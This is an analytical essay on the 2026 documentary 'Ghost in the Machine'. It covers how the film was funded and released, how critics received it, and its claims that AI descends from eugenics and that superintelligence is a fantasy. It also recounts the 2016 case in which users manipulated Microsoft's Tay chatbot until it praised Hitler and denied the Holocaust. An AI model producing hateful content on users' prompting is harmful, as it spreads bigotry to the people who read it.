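# How critics received Valerie Veatch's AI documentary "Ghost in the Machine"

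## The film and how it reached audiences

Valerie Veatch wrote, directed, produced and edited *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2026 American documentary about the history of artificial intelligence (AI). It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in Utah on January 26, 2026, and US public television broadcast it on September 14. Veatch argues that today's AI descends from eugenics, a movement that began in the late 19th century and sought to "improve" human populations by controlling who has children. She sees the influence of eugenics in the ideas behind AI, its statistical methods and the culture of the people who build it. The title phrase comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it in 1949 to mock the belief that the mind exists apart from the body, according to POV Magazine's *Ghost in the Machine Review* (2026).

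Veatch comes from Seattle and, according to The Nerve, now lives in Kent, in south-east England. *Ghost in the Machine* was her third film to premiere at Sundance, as The Utah Review's *A robust intellectually curious inquiry into the Not AI motif* (2026) points out. The first two, *Me @ the Zoo* (2012), which she directed with Chris Moukarbel, and *Love Child* (2014), also dealt with then-new technologies, and HBO showed both.

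### From Sora to eugenics

The project began in 2024, when a friend signed Veatch up for a group of artists who were trying out Sora, a video generator from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that works from written descriptions. She was not making films then and did not own a laptop. At first she enjoyed the company of other artists in the group's chat, but the images soon put her off. They included racial stereotypes and sexualised women that she had not asked for. When she requested women standing in a coffee shop, the figure wore less with each new version of the request. Veatch told this story to anlen and Cizek in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, an interview for *Documentary* magazine.

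Veatch assumed OpenAI did not know, so she wrote to its liaison for artists, who offered her a document in which to collect her research. An incident in the group, which she does not describe, then convinced her that the company did not care. Around January 2025 OpenAI referred her to an outside specialist in diversity and equity. In Filmmaker's *We Will Be Passing Out Little NOT AI Buttons to Our Audiences*, another interview from the days before the premiere, Veatch adds that someone told her that engineers do not prioritise social issues. She also says she found the referral insulting because it treated a fault in the product as an "equity initiative".

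This is one person's account of a private exchange, and neither interview includes a reply from OpenAI. Veatch points to reporting in *Wired* on biased outputs, which would support her complaint about the images but not her version of how the company handled it. *The gen AI Kool-Aid tastes like eugenics* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026), first published by The Verge, retells the episode and also begins from her experience. Her account explains her motive well enough but is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

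Veatch came to the subject of eugenics later. She started reading research papers to find out why the images looked as they did, followed the footnotes, and called the researchers. One of the first was Dan McQuillan, who wrote *Resisting AI*. McQuillan mentioned a connection between AI and eugenics, which Veatch told the critic Victor Stiff she had not known about (Stiff, 2026, *Valerie Veatch on Ghost in the Machine and Doing the Cringe*).

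### Making it

Veatch made the film from nearly forty Zoom interviews with historians, computer scientists, philosophers, linguists and human rights activists, which she cut together with archive clips. The credits on the broadcaster's page for the documentary, Independent Lens' *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), list 38 people. They attribute the scenes in Memphis to the news organisation More Perfect Union, and those of Kenyan data workers to a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry.

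Veatch did not ask contributors to sign releases before their interviews. She told Filmmaker that she did not want to misrepresent anyone, so she wanted them to see how the finished film used their ideas before deciding whether to take part. This was considerate and makes crude misquotation less likely. But because the people on screen had a chance to approve the result, their later praise is weak evidence of the film's quality.

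Veatch had little money for the film. She told The Nerve that the usual funders did not want a film critical of technology. When anlen and Cizek asked about her budget, she gave no figure but said she had paid for everything herself apart from some grant money for archive footage. She estimates that meeting the style guidelines of Netflix, HBO or Showtime costs at least $1 million. She used webcam interviews because they were what she could afford, though she has since come to like the authenticity she thinks they lend.

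The film was closer to "self-funded" when it went to Sundance than when it went to television. Its credits now name the Ford Foundation's JustFilms programme as an associate. The Independent Television Service (ITVS), the San Francisco non-profit that produces the public television series Independent Lens, labels the film "Newly Funded" on its page *Ghost in the Machine* (2026). Neither organisation gives an amount.

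"Ghost in the Machine" is an essay film, a documentary that argues a case through assembled clips, interviews and commentary. It has eight chapters, the last titled "Slopoganda". Veatch started with three sections, went to five, and settled on eight only near the end of the edit. In August 2025 she still had nearly eight hours of selected interview footage on her timeline. She narrates occasionally, which she would normally avoid, and labels images on screen as "AI" or "NOT AI".

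### The release

Sundance put the film in NEXT, its section for formally inventive work. According to the festival's programme page, *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the film premiered at the Yarrow Theatre in Park City, then streamed to press and industry from January 28 and to the public from January 29 to February 1.

Distributors usually release a film in stages: festivals first, then cinemas, then paid rental, then television. The gaps protect each stage from the next, since fewer people will buy a cinema ticket for a film they can rent at home. Veatch ran most of the stages at once. She explained why in *Inside the "Ghost in the Machine" Release* (2026), from Kinema, a company that rents films online and organises community screenings.

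Before Sundance, Veatch had already concluded that distributors were buying little and were especially unlikely to buy a film so hostile to powerful companies. She also saw nothing to gain by waiting, because the public argument about AI was happening then. At a panel during the festival, she heard Kinema's chief executive, Christie Marchese, talk about community screenings. Until then, Veatch had thought of Kinema as "a thing you do when you don't have distribution". She came away thinking that group screenings were the point, because she wanted people to watch the film together and then talk about it. If that is the goal, it doesn't matter if one release window takes viewers from another.

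Veatch was preparing to release the film herself when she got a television deal. Her interview on Doc Talk, a podcast from the trade publication Deadline, prompted Noland Walker of ITVS to contact her. Matthew Carey reported in Deadline on March 13 that the PBS series Independent Lens had acquired the film. Veatch told the broadcaster about her existing plans. PBS was a little nervous at first about so much exposure before the broadcast, but by her account it came round as the calendar of screenings filled up.

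Smith College in Massachusetts screened the film on March 26 with Jessie Daniels, one of the interviewees, according to the college's *movie screening + talkback* (2026). The podcast Computer Says Maybe reported that rentals and bookings opened through Kinema the next day, with proceeds going towards the film's production. A rental cost $20. A few American art-house cinemas also began showing the film in March, and the festivals Hot Docs in Toronto and SIFF in Seattle followed in April and May.

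According to Kinema, the film first screened in Britain around March, and its full release opened in five cities in June. Film Review Daily's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), a British review, gives the release date as June 5. The Curzon in London kept the film for three weeks, the longest run that Kinema mentions.

After six months Kinema counted 20 festivals, 10 cinemas in the US and Britain, and more than 60 community screenings. Most cinema runs lasted one to four nights. Universities, reading groups and AI interest groups booked the community screenings. Veatch agreed to almost all of them, and accepted whatever terms cinemas offered. Universities can buy a licence to show the film in public, which she learned to pitch as the right to hold an event about AI on campus. She does not mind if a teacher just rents the film for $20 and shows it to a class. She held the film back only in Zurich,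 where she wanted the autumn film festival to show it first.

These are respectable booking numbers for a director with a part-time team of three, but Kinema doesn't report attendance or income. Bookings can be small, and Veatch speaks happily of reaching groups of 25 people in New Zealand.

The broadcast on September 14 opened the 28th season of Independent Lens, and Veatch expected it to bring the largest audience of the run. PBS also made the film free to watch online until December 13. On October 6 Deadline scheduled a panel with Veatch and two of her interviewees, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The registration form for the event, Deadline's *Ghost in the Machine*, includes a question about whether guests belong to the film academies, the Golden Globes or the Hollywood guilds, which suggests the organisers had awards voters in mind.

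### Who has a stake

Much of the published comment on the film comes from people who helped to make, sell or show it. The clearest case is ITVS, whose press release of August 14, *"Ghost in the Machine," A Gripping and Urgently Relevant Investigative Documentary* (2026), quotes warm praise from Lois Vossen of Independent Lens and also lists Vossen among the film's executive producers. Kinema earns money from rentals and bookings. The Sundance Institute, which runs the festival that selected the film, published an enthusiastic report of the premiere on its website, *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026). Adams counts Keira Havens and Nick Rodello among the film's experts; the credits list Havens as associate producer and a Nicholas Rodelo as researcher.

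The interviewees have a different kind of stake in the film, since it presents their own research and several of them toured with the film. Bender spoke at the Sundance premiere and was due to attend in Seattle before the October panel. Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in the data behind AI systems, took questions in Dublin in June. Computer Says Maybe also has a stake, because its host, Alix Dunn, appears in the film.

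IFI's *Ghost in the Machine + Q&A* (2026), the Irish Film Institute's notice for the Dublin screening, presents AI "not as a neutral system of algorithms" but as the product of racism, misogyny, eugenics and entrenched power. The same promotional sentence, with small changes, appears in the ITVS press release and on Deadline's registration page, so the three should count as one description. Deadline is also hard to treat as an independent source because it reported on the film, accidentally brokered its television deal and hosted its panel.

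The film's website, *Ghost in the Machine* (Veatch, 2026), quotes only favourable reviews, as film websites do. For The Guardian's review, it prints four star symbols next to the words "5 stars".

Interviews by journalists such as Stiff or Pulliam-Moore fall in between. The interviewers have no stake in the film, but most of the content comes from Veatch, so the interviews are good evidence of what she meant but poor evidence of whether she is right. Reviews by critics who had no part in the film are better sources for judgments of it. These include reviews from POV Magazine, Film Review Daily, the Quebec site Le Petit Septième (2026) and 3 Brothers Film's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026). The last two reviewers were not persuaded by Veatch's argument.

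### Two versions

Those critics did not all see the same version of the film. Its running time fell by about 13 minutes during 2026, judging by the lengths that the Belcourt in Nashville, SIFF, DocHouse in London, Queen's Film Theatre in Belfast, Milwaukee Film and PBS listed online for *Ghost in the Machine*.

| Date in 2026 | Screening | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 26 | Sundance premiere | 110 min | Sundance Film Festival |
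| April 15 | Nashville | 110 min | Belcourt |
| April 30 and May 1 | Hot Docs, Toronto | 110 min | Le Petit Septième |
| May 10–11 | Seattle | 110 min | SIFF |
| June 5 | UK release | 96 min | Film Review Daily |
| June 6 | Dublin | 97 min | IFI |
| June 18 | London, last screening | 96 min | DocHouse |
| June 18 | Belfast | 110 min | Queen's Film Theatre |
| September 14 | US broadcast | 96 min 43 s | PBS |
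| September 26 | Milwaukee | 95 min | Milwaukee Film |

Playback speed cannot account for the drop, because running a film at the European television rate of 25 frames a second instead of 24 would shorten 110 minutes only to about 106. The Milwaukee organisers state that their times cover the film alone, so a discussion does not affect their figure. The Belfast listing probably repeats an older figure. ITVS gives 120 minutes, which looks like a two-hour television slot and not a third version.

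Veatch has confirmed part of this. Around the time of Hot Docs, she told Stiff that since Sundance she had removed more of the AI-generated images, replacing them with licensed stock footage and keeping a few. Replacing shots does not shorten a film, so she must also have made other cuts, which she has not specified. In August, ITVS still described the film as having eight chapters.

It is harder to say when the new version replaced the old one. The 3 Brothers Film reviewer at Hot Docs still noticed more AI-generated footage than one would expect in an anti-AI film. Perhaps the Toronto festival showed the old version, the critic watched an earlier copy, or the AI images Veatch kept were enough to give that impression. January reviews almost certainly describe the longer film and British reviews from June the shorter one, but spring reviews could describe either. A January reviewer's complaint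 about length or AI images may therefore not apply to the version television viewers saw in September.

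## The claim that AI descends from eugenics

Veatch tells the history as one continuous story, but it contains five claims, and any of them could be true without the next:

1. Scientists began to measure intelligence as part of the eugenics movement.
2. Eugenicists invented statistical methods that machine learning, the technique behind today's AI, still relies on.
3. The physicist William Shockley carried eugenic ideology into Silicon Valley through Stanford University.
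4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, depends on the eugenicists' notion of intelligence.
5. Today's AI systems therefore reproduce eugenic thinking.

People who describe the film also disagree about how much it claims. PBS says that AI and eugenics "share the same origins", which would make them related without AI descending from eugenics. anlen and Cizek go much further, summarizing the film as saying that the concept of intelligence and the whole field of statistics "were constructed to justify white supremacy". Few reviewers say which version they accept.

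### What critics made of the history

Most reviewers accepted the claim that AI descends from eugenics, including several who didn't like the film. Sara Clements gave the film five out of ten in Next Best Picture's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) but thought the connection between 19th-century race science and AI was its most compelling part. Alan French gave it a D+ in InSession Film's *'Ghost in the Machine' is Already Behind the Times* (2026) but wrote that it "unquestionably has the goods" in its research. The critic for In Review Online found the history convincing and the later material on the present day sloppy. Dave Giannini, in Geek Vibes Nation's *'Ghost In The Machine' Review* (2026), found the eugenics section the most interesting but "incredibly rushed", and thought it could have filled the whole running time.

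Two favourable reviews, Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* and film scholar Aviva Dove-Viebahn's *Sundance 2026* (2026) in Ms. Magazine, accept the thesis more or less whole. Engadget's reviewer already knew most of the film's material but had not heard about the eugenics of Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics. This is a reason for caution about the general agreement, because film critics can judge whether Veatch tells the history persuasively, but those new to it will struggle to notice what she left out.

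The reviewer at 3 Brothers Film rejects the claim most clearly, calling the premise "convincing until you give it any thought". The reviewer objects to the straight line the film draws from 19th-century racial theory to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, and points out that clips of Zuckerberg being embarrassing don't show that he has more in common with past ideologues than any other billionaire. This is a fair complaint about the end of the film's argument, but the reviewer doesn't dispute any particular fact about Galton or Pearson.

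Muldowney and Bender (2026) call the film "rich, historically grounded and well-researched" in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. Emily Bender is one of Veatch's interviewees. She also appears in *The AI Doc*, another documentary from the same festival, which the article pans, so taking part does not guarantee her praise. But Veatch's film takes Bender's side in the argument about AI, so her endorsement is weak evidence that its history is accurate.

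Muldowney and Bender also suggest that some of the bad reviews come from people who don't want the AI industry's story challenged, and they mock French's headline. French, however, agrees with Veatch about the history. Chase Hutchinson similarly writes in TheWrap's *'Ghost in the Machine' Review* (2026) that only "the most self-serving of AI evangelists" would deny the film's rigour. The 3 Brothers Film reviewer denies it but is no evangelist, since that critic most admired the sequence about badly paid Kenyan data workers.

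### Galton, Spearman and the first tests

Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He believed that people inherit ability much as they inherit height, and in 1884 he opened a laboratory in London to measure visitors' senses and reaction times.

Twenty years later the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained this. To find *g*, a researcher gives many people the same set of tests, measures how closely the scores on each pair of tests correlate, and calculates the one factor that accounts for as much of the correlation as possible. This factor summarises differences between people, and may or may not correspond to anything in the brain.

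Clements reports that Spearman's factor "was explicitly designed to reinforce white superiority" and became the basis for American sterilisation laws. This is overstated. Spearman's 1904 study drew mainly on English schoolchildren and did not compare races. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and the tests that American officials later used to label people "feeble-minded" were mostly based on Alfred Binet's work in Paris. Binet designed his test in 1905 to find pupils who needed extra help, and he argued against treating a score as fixed for life. American psychologists such as Henry Goddard then used it for eugenic purposes.

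Spearman did later suggest that a minimum level of *g* might one day decide who could vote and have children. Intelligence testing developed alongside eugenics, and eugenicists did terrible things with it. But the stronger claim, that testing began as a eugenic project, is much truer of Galton than of Binet.

Clements also repeats a story that Adolf Hitler called Leon Whitney's *The Case for Sterilization* a "bible". Historians usually tell this story about another American book, Madison Grant's *The Passing of the Great Race*, and it comes from Whitney's own recollection. The mix-up could be the reviewer's or the film's. Either way, American eugenics did influence Germany. In his Film Threat review, *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), Bradley Gibson cites the film's figure of almost 400,000 people sterilised under the Nazis.

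### What machine learning took from eugenicists

The case is strongest for Pearson. *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* (Clayton, 2020) describes University College London as a centre of the eugenics movement because of Galton and two intellectual heirs, Pearson and Ronald Fisher. All three were eugenicists who made basic contributions to statistics.

Pearson's best-known tool is the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Galton had developed the idea from body measurements, and Pearson published the modern formula in 1896 in a paper on heredity. Adams quotes one of the film's interviewees, Ezekiel Dixon-Román, as saying that many models from Pearson and his colleagues "emerged specifically out of eugenics", which is true of correlation.

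The claim that AI descends from eugenics is not true of machine learning as a whole. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, measuring how wrong the prediction was, and adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. The parts of this procedure have separate histories, and several are older than eugenics or had nothing to do with it.

| Method | Origin | First purpose | Tie to eugenics |
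|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (choosing the line with the smallest squared errors) | Adrien-Marie Legendre, 1805 | Orbits of comets | None; Galton was born in 1822 |
| Gradient descent (reducing an error step by step) | Augustin-Louis Cauchy, 1847 | Astronomical calculation | None |
| Correlation | Galton, 1888; Pearson, 1896 | Body measurements and heredity | Direct |
| Principal components (compressing many measurements into a few) | Pearson, 1901 | Fitting lines and planes to scattered points | Through its author; the problem is one of geometry |
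| Factor analysis | Spearman, 1904 | Finding *g* | Close |
| Markov chains (predicting the next item from the last) | Andrey Markov, 1906 | Probability theory, then the letters in a Pushkin poem | None |

Markov's count of letters in *Eugene Onegin*, published in 1913, is a closer ancestor of ChatGPT than anything Pearson did.

Pulliam-Moore credits Pearson with logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Verge later corrected the article's original term, "logical regression", but kept the attribution to Pearson. Pierre François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in the 1830s to describe population growth, and Joseph Berkson turned it into a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes in 1944, eight years after Pearson died.

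Ms. Magazine's version of the claim is even less precise. Dove-Viebahn writes that eugenics relied on "the same kinds of algorithms" as many philosophies of machine learning. An algorithm is any set of step-by-step instructions, including long division, so this comparison doesn't show that AI descends from eugenics. Muldowney and Bender make a stronger argument when they say that machine learning is applied statistics. Eugenicists developed an important part of statistics, but they did not found the field, which also grew out of astronomy, insurance and the counting of births and deaths.

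According to a review published by the Social Science Research Council, the scholarly book *Disabling Intelligences* by Williams traces eugenics through statistics to AI, much as Veatch does, but also criticizes discussions of "AI" that don't specify the technology. Specifying it could make Veatch's claim more exact, because a program that scores loan applicants and one that makes videos have different origins. Her claim about methods is more plausible for the loan program.

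### Shockley, McCarthy and Stanford

Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor, the tiny switch that engineers use to build computer chips. That year he also opened a semiconductor laboratory in Mountain View, California, and he later taught at Stanford. He was also an open racist. Adams describes a television clip in the film where Shockley proposes a "voluntary sterilization bonus plan", which would pay people with low test scores to be sterilised.

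Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026), an admiring newsletter, concludes from the film that eugenics was central to the founding of Silicon Valley, and offers Shockley's Wikipedia entry as a sample of the evidence. That is a broad claim to support with one man. Clements says Shockley mentored people who became important in the Valley. Shockley did hire them, but eight of them quit in 1957, largely because they could not stand working for him, and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of the eight later started Intel. Shockley's public campaign about race and heredity began only in the mid-1960s, and Film Threat dates his talk of "dysgenics", the supposed genetic decline of humanity, to 1970. By then his own company had failed commercially and Fairchild was well established.

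Engadget's reviewer adds that Shockley fostered a culture that favoured white men while he was a Stanford professor, and so shaped how Silicon Valley looks today. That may be true, but American engineering in the 1960s was also overwhelmingly white and male in places where Shockley had no influence.

The same review speculates that Shockley's ideas may have influenced John McCarthy, whom it places at Stanford and credits with inventing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955. The dates rule out any such influence on the term itself. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reports that the Oxford English Dictionary traces the phrase to a grant application from the summer of that year. That application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), places McCarthy at Dartmouth College in New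 Hampshire. He moved to Stanford in 1962, and Shockley joined the faculty in 1963. One of McCarthy's co-authors, Claude Shannon, had worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories at the same time as Shockley, but that is weak evidence that they shared an ideology.

Screen Anarchy's *Sundance 2026 Review* (2026) makes a related mistake when it says AI entered the scientific vocabulary "first at Stanford". The mistake may not come from the film, since Muldowney and Bender mention that it includes the Dartmouth workshop. Still, two reviewers came away believing that AI began at Stanford, which makes the link between Shockley and McCarthy look much more direct than it was.

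McCarthy also differed from the statisticians in wanting machines to reason with formal logic, and much of the field followed him for decades. Statistical learning became dominant only from the 1990s onward. The lines of influence from Pearson and McCarthy were therefore separate for most of the 20th century, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

Stanford was also connected to eugenics through Lewis Terman, a psychologist there and a committed eugenicist, who adapted Binet's test for American use in 1916. His son Frederick, who ran the engineering school and then became provost, did more than almost anyone to build up the electronics industry around the university. The Termans' history is better evidence than Shockley's that eugenics was respectable at the institution Silicon Valley grew out of, but it does not show that Frederick used his father's ideas to decide what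 to build.

### From *g* to AGI

Clements writes that the film presents AGI as "the direct descendant" of Spearman's factor. The In Review Online critic writes that when executives on screen start predicting AGI, the viewer is still thinking about the earlier chapters on eugenics. Much of the connection comes from the shared word "general", but the two ideas differ, and someone can believe in AGI while thinking that *g* is nonsense. Spearman's *g* describes how people vary. If everyone on Earth got identical scores, there would be no *g* to calculate, yet a machine could still match those people or fall short of them.

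Dove-Viebahn asks the harder question of how anyone can measure intelligence without a standard for who or what has it. Any standard for "human-level" intelligence has to include some abilities and leave out others, and there is no neutral way to choose them. That is a good reason to distrust announcements that AGI has arrived, whether or not AI descends from Galton's eugenics.

The founding documents offer little support for the thesis. McCarthy and colleagues proposed that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", and their examples were using language, forming concepts, solving problems and self-improvement. This passage is about describing abilities and does not rank people. Veatch also shows McCarthy in London in 1973, at a televised debate on whether AI research was worth funding, admitting that he chose the term "artificial intelligence"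 to raise money for the summer study. Several reviewers enjoyed this clip, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because a term chosen to please funders is unlikely to express a precise theory of human worth.

Better evidence came in 2023, when *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Microsoft researchers about OpenAI's GPT-4, opened with a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics had signed in 1994. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote that statement during the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class that was notorious for its discussion of race. The statement also discusses differences in average IQ between racial groups. The definition covers reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and could have come from almost any source, but these AGI researchers took it from the *g* tradition.

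Clements and Gibson both single out the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) influenced Musk and others. Clements writes that it promotes selecting embryos. Bostrom discusses embryo selection as one of several routes to greater intelligence. This is recognisably the old eugenic aim, though parents would choose instead of the state. But embryo selection is a proposal about human reproduction, and building a chatbot does not require it.

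### Tay and the stereotyped images

Veatch opens the film with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and shut down within a day, after it praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. In Black Agenda Report's *Exorcising AI* (2026), Anthony Karefa Rogers-Wright asks how Tay could become a bigot so quickly, and credits Veatch with the answer that AI derives from eugenics.

Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, blamed Tay's behavior on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", in a statement quoted by a news report in the AI Incident Database. PCWorld reported a common belief that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it both parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Lee did not confirm the details. Microsoft has an interest in blaming outsiders, and it could be faulted for releasing a bot that was so easy to abuse. But bad inputs and careless design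 are a much simpler explanation, and one that holds whatever Galton believed. Microsoft was also running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for a different set of users in China. It had tens of millions of users and had not had the same problem.

Most of the film's admirers explain Tay this way too. Hutchinson describes it "gobbling up all the hateful trash on the Internet", and Clements calls AI a mirror. Even the host who introduced the PBS Wisconsin broadcast told viewers that Tay repeated the hate speech it was exposed to, just after saying that Galton's theories had filtered into tech culture.

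The same goes for the stereotyped images that started Veatch on the project. She told Pulliam-Moore about a woman of colour in the Sora artists' group who asked for pictures of herself in an art gallery. The model kept her braids and clothes but made her white. If most of the gallery photographs in a model's training data show white visitors, the model will tend to put white people in galleries. The data reflect a history of exclusion that is far wider than eugenics.

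In Pulliam-Moore's reading, Veatch accepts that models produce hateful material because they learned from it, and uses the history to explain why companies seem so uninterested in fixing it. This claim is more defensible, but cost, haste and the difficulty of the problem could also explain why it persists. Companies have also tried to fix it. In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 to show a wider range of people, and in 2024 Google had to suspend Gemini's generation of pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour, a fiasco that indifference doesn't explain.

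### Whether a bad origin matters

Jason Gorber, who admired the film, made the most important objection to it in POV Magazine. He accepts that the techniques behind AI have an ugly past but argues that this "does not inherently doom the result". He considers it an open question whether people can put tools made for evil to good use, and thinks the film should have debated it. Instead, he writes, the film repeats some of its more tenuous claims several times "without even the semblance of counterargument".

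The mistake Gorber has in mind is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which means judging an idea or a tool by where it came from instead of by what it is now. Fisher, a eugenicist, made random assignment a standard part of farm experiments in the 1920s, and medical researchers now use it to find out whether drugs work. If Pearson's correlation coefficient taints a language model, then Fisher's methods ought to taint a vaccine trial too, but nobody thinks the trial is eugenic or its results less reliable because of him.

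Dan McQuillan, one of Veatch's interviewees, argues that AI shares eugenics' logic as well as its origin. In *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary*, an article published by Goldsmiths, the university where he works, he argues that AI still turns people into data, ranks them, and passes off unequal treatment as scientific necessity. "The vocabulary has changed but the underlying logic has not," he says, and the link "is not metaphorical". On this view, pointing to AI's inheritance from eugenics is not a fallacy, because the inherited assumptions and institutions are still active.

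This is the best reply Veatch could make, and for some systems it succeeds. In 2016 two researchers in Shanghai, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a program to tell convicted criminals from other men by their faces. Galton had tried to find the criminal face in the 1870s by overlaying photographs of prisoners. Both projects relied on the assumption that character shows in the body and that a scientist can read it there. Software that scores welfare claimants or predicts who will reoffend is a less exact match, but it does sort people, and the results have consequences for them.

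McQuillan's reply is much weaker when applied to a program that translates a letter or finds a bug in code, because such a program doesn't rank people. Where the reply does succeed, it is because of what the system does today. Critics of face-reading software could make their full case without mentioning Galton, though he helps explain why the idea keeps coming back. The history is not enough to support Giannini's conclusion that the foundation is "rotten to the core" and that people must therefore reconsider everything about AI.

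Wendy Chun, a media theorist, has studied the same eugenic roots, but in *Discriminating Data* (2021) she declines to condemn the tools of machine learning "as inherently eugenicist". She tries instead to understand their limitations, and uses some of the tools herself. She also doubts that a program which merely recognises black faces better will do anything about discriminatory policing. Her position keeps most of what is valuable in Veatch's history while allowing for different conclusions about different systems.

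## The claim that superintelligence is a fantasy

Veatch also rejects both sides of a common public debate about AI's future. "Doomers" think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from people, while "boomers" expect it to bring wealth and cure diseases. Veatch told Filmmaker that they are "two sides of the same coin". In her view, both accept that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) is real, or that AI will inevitably replace humans. She finds this laughable and says the "existential crisis" is manufactured. She told anlen and Cizek that it is "a lie" that a computer can think and will replace humanity.

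As part of her case, she traces the idea of general intelligence to eugenics, and her narration treats the predictions of the science fiction writers Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov as fantasies that shaped Silicon Valley's philosophy, according to Gibson's Film Threat review. But science fiction writers are sometimes right. In 1945 Clarke proposed relaying radio signals through satellites that stay above one point on the equator, and broadcasters have used such satellites since the 1960s.

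The rest of Veatch's case is closer to mockery. When people on screen talk about superintelligence, she cuts to absurd AI-generated scenes, such as a man putting on two pairs of glasses. They make a decent joke about sales talk, but they are poor evidence of what later systems will be able to do.

Veatch is right that doomers and boomers both think superintelligence is possible, but their agreement doesn't make them wrong. Most doomers also reject the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to persuade governments to prevent it.

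### What reviewers took from the film

Several reviewers went further than Veatch. Gibson writes that a language model "doesn't generate new thoughts" and only produces answers from its training data. Cineccentric's two-and-a-half-star review calls artificial intelligence an oxymoron because the algorithms "only regurgitate pre-digested data". Clements reports that the film's interviewees describe AI as a loose collection of tools that "simply sort through massive amounts of data". Adams, writing for the Sundance Institute, which has a stake in the film, says AI was "purely theoretical" in McCarthy's day and "remains so now".

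Other reviewers took nearly the opposite message from the film. Mansel Stimpson of Film Review Daily understood that AGI could soon come close to equalling humans, and that superintelligence is the long-term aim. Screen Anarchy complains that Musk and Altman barely mention the "potentially catastrophic effects" of AI replacing workers throughout the economy, a fear that makes sense only if AI can do the work. Gibson concludes that either AI is "all vapor and hype" or machines will soon run the world for their creators' profit. Gibson scored the film nine out of ten, and if even an admirer can't tell which is true, Veatch has not made this part of her argument clear.

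The same split appeared after the September broadcast. On September 17, Mark Hurst, who writes the Creative Good newsletter, welcomed the film as an answer to the "madness currently gripping the tech press", which he says wants to report only on whether AI will kill everyone. He blames this coverage on "oligarchs" who need to keep the AI bubble inflated. Hurst had no part in the film, but he is an ally who calls it a good summary of his own work over the past decade, and his newsletter had already featured several of its interviewees.

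KPBS, the public broadcaster in San Diego, discussed the film in a 16-minute segment on September 23. The segment's description, *'Ghost in the Machine' explores AI's roots in eugenics* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026), begins with "growing concerns about the safety of AI" and then turns to eugenics and the human toll of powering AI. So the station used public worry about AI as a reason to discuss the film, while Hurst hoped the film would counteract some of that worry. However, KPBS may have meant something other than the risk of extinction by "safety."

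These reactions mix four claims that each need their own evidence: that AI cannot produce anything new, that companies exaggerate to attract money, that AI's spread is not inevitable, and that present harms matter more than speculative ones.

### Whether AI can produce anything new

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the releases the next day in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

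The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the permanent and the determinant. To find the permanent, you choose one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and add up the products from every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

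A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 quintillion of these products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find it in a few thousand steps. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. Anthropic's proof shows that for large *n*, any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid, where *c* is some fixed positive number. This eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but enough to settle the conjecture.

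The models could not have copied these proofs from their training data, because nobody had found a proof before. Both proofs also have versions written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so readers don't have to trust the companies or Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI.

Aaronson says that both proofs end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book", so a defender of the "regurgitation" view could reply that the models recombined old methods. But human mathematicians do that too, and neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni developed to attack this kind of problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls the result the year's most important in the field, at least "for now".

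In another example, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a faster way to compute the cheapest set of links connecting a network, and wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about what problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson recounts that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper horribly written.

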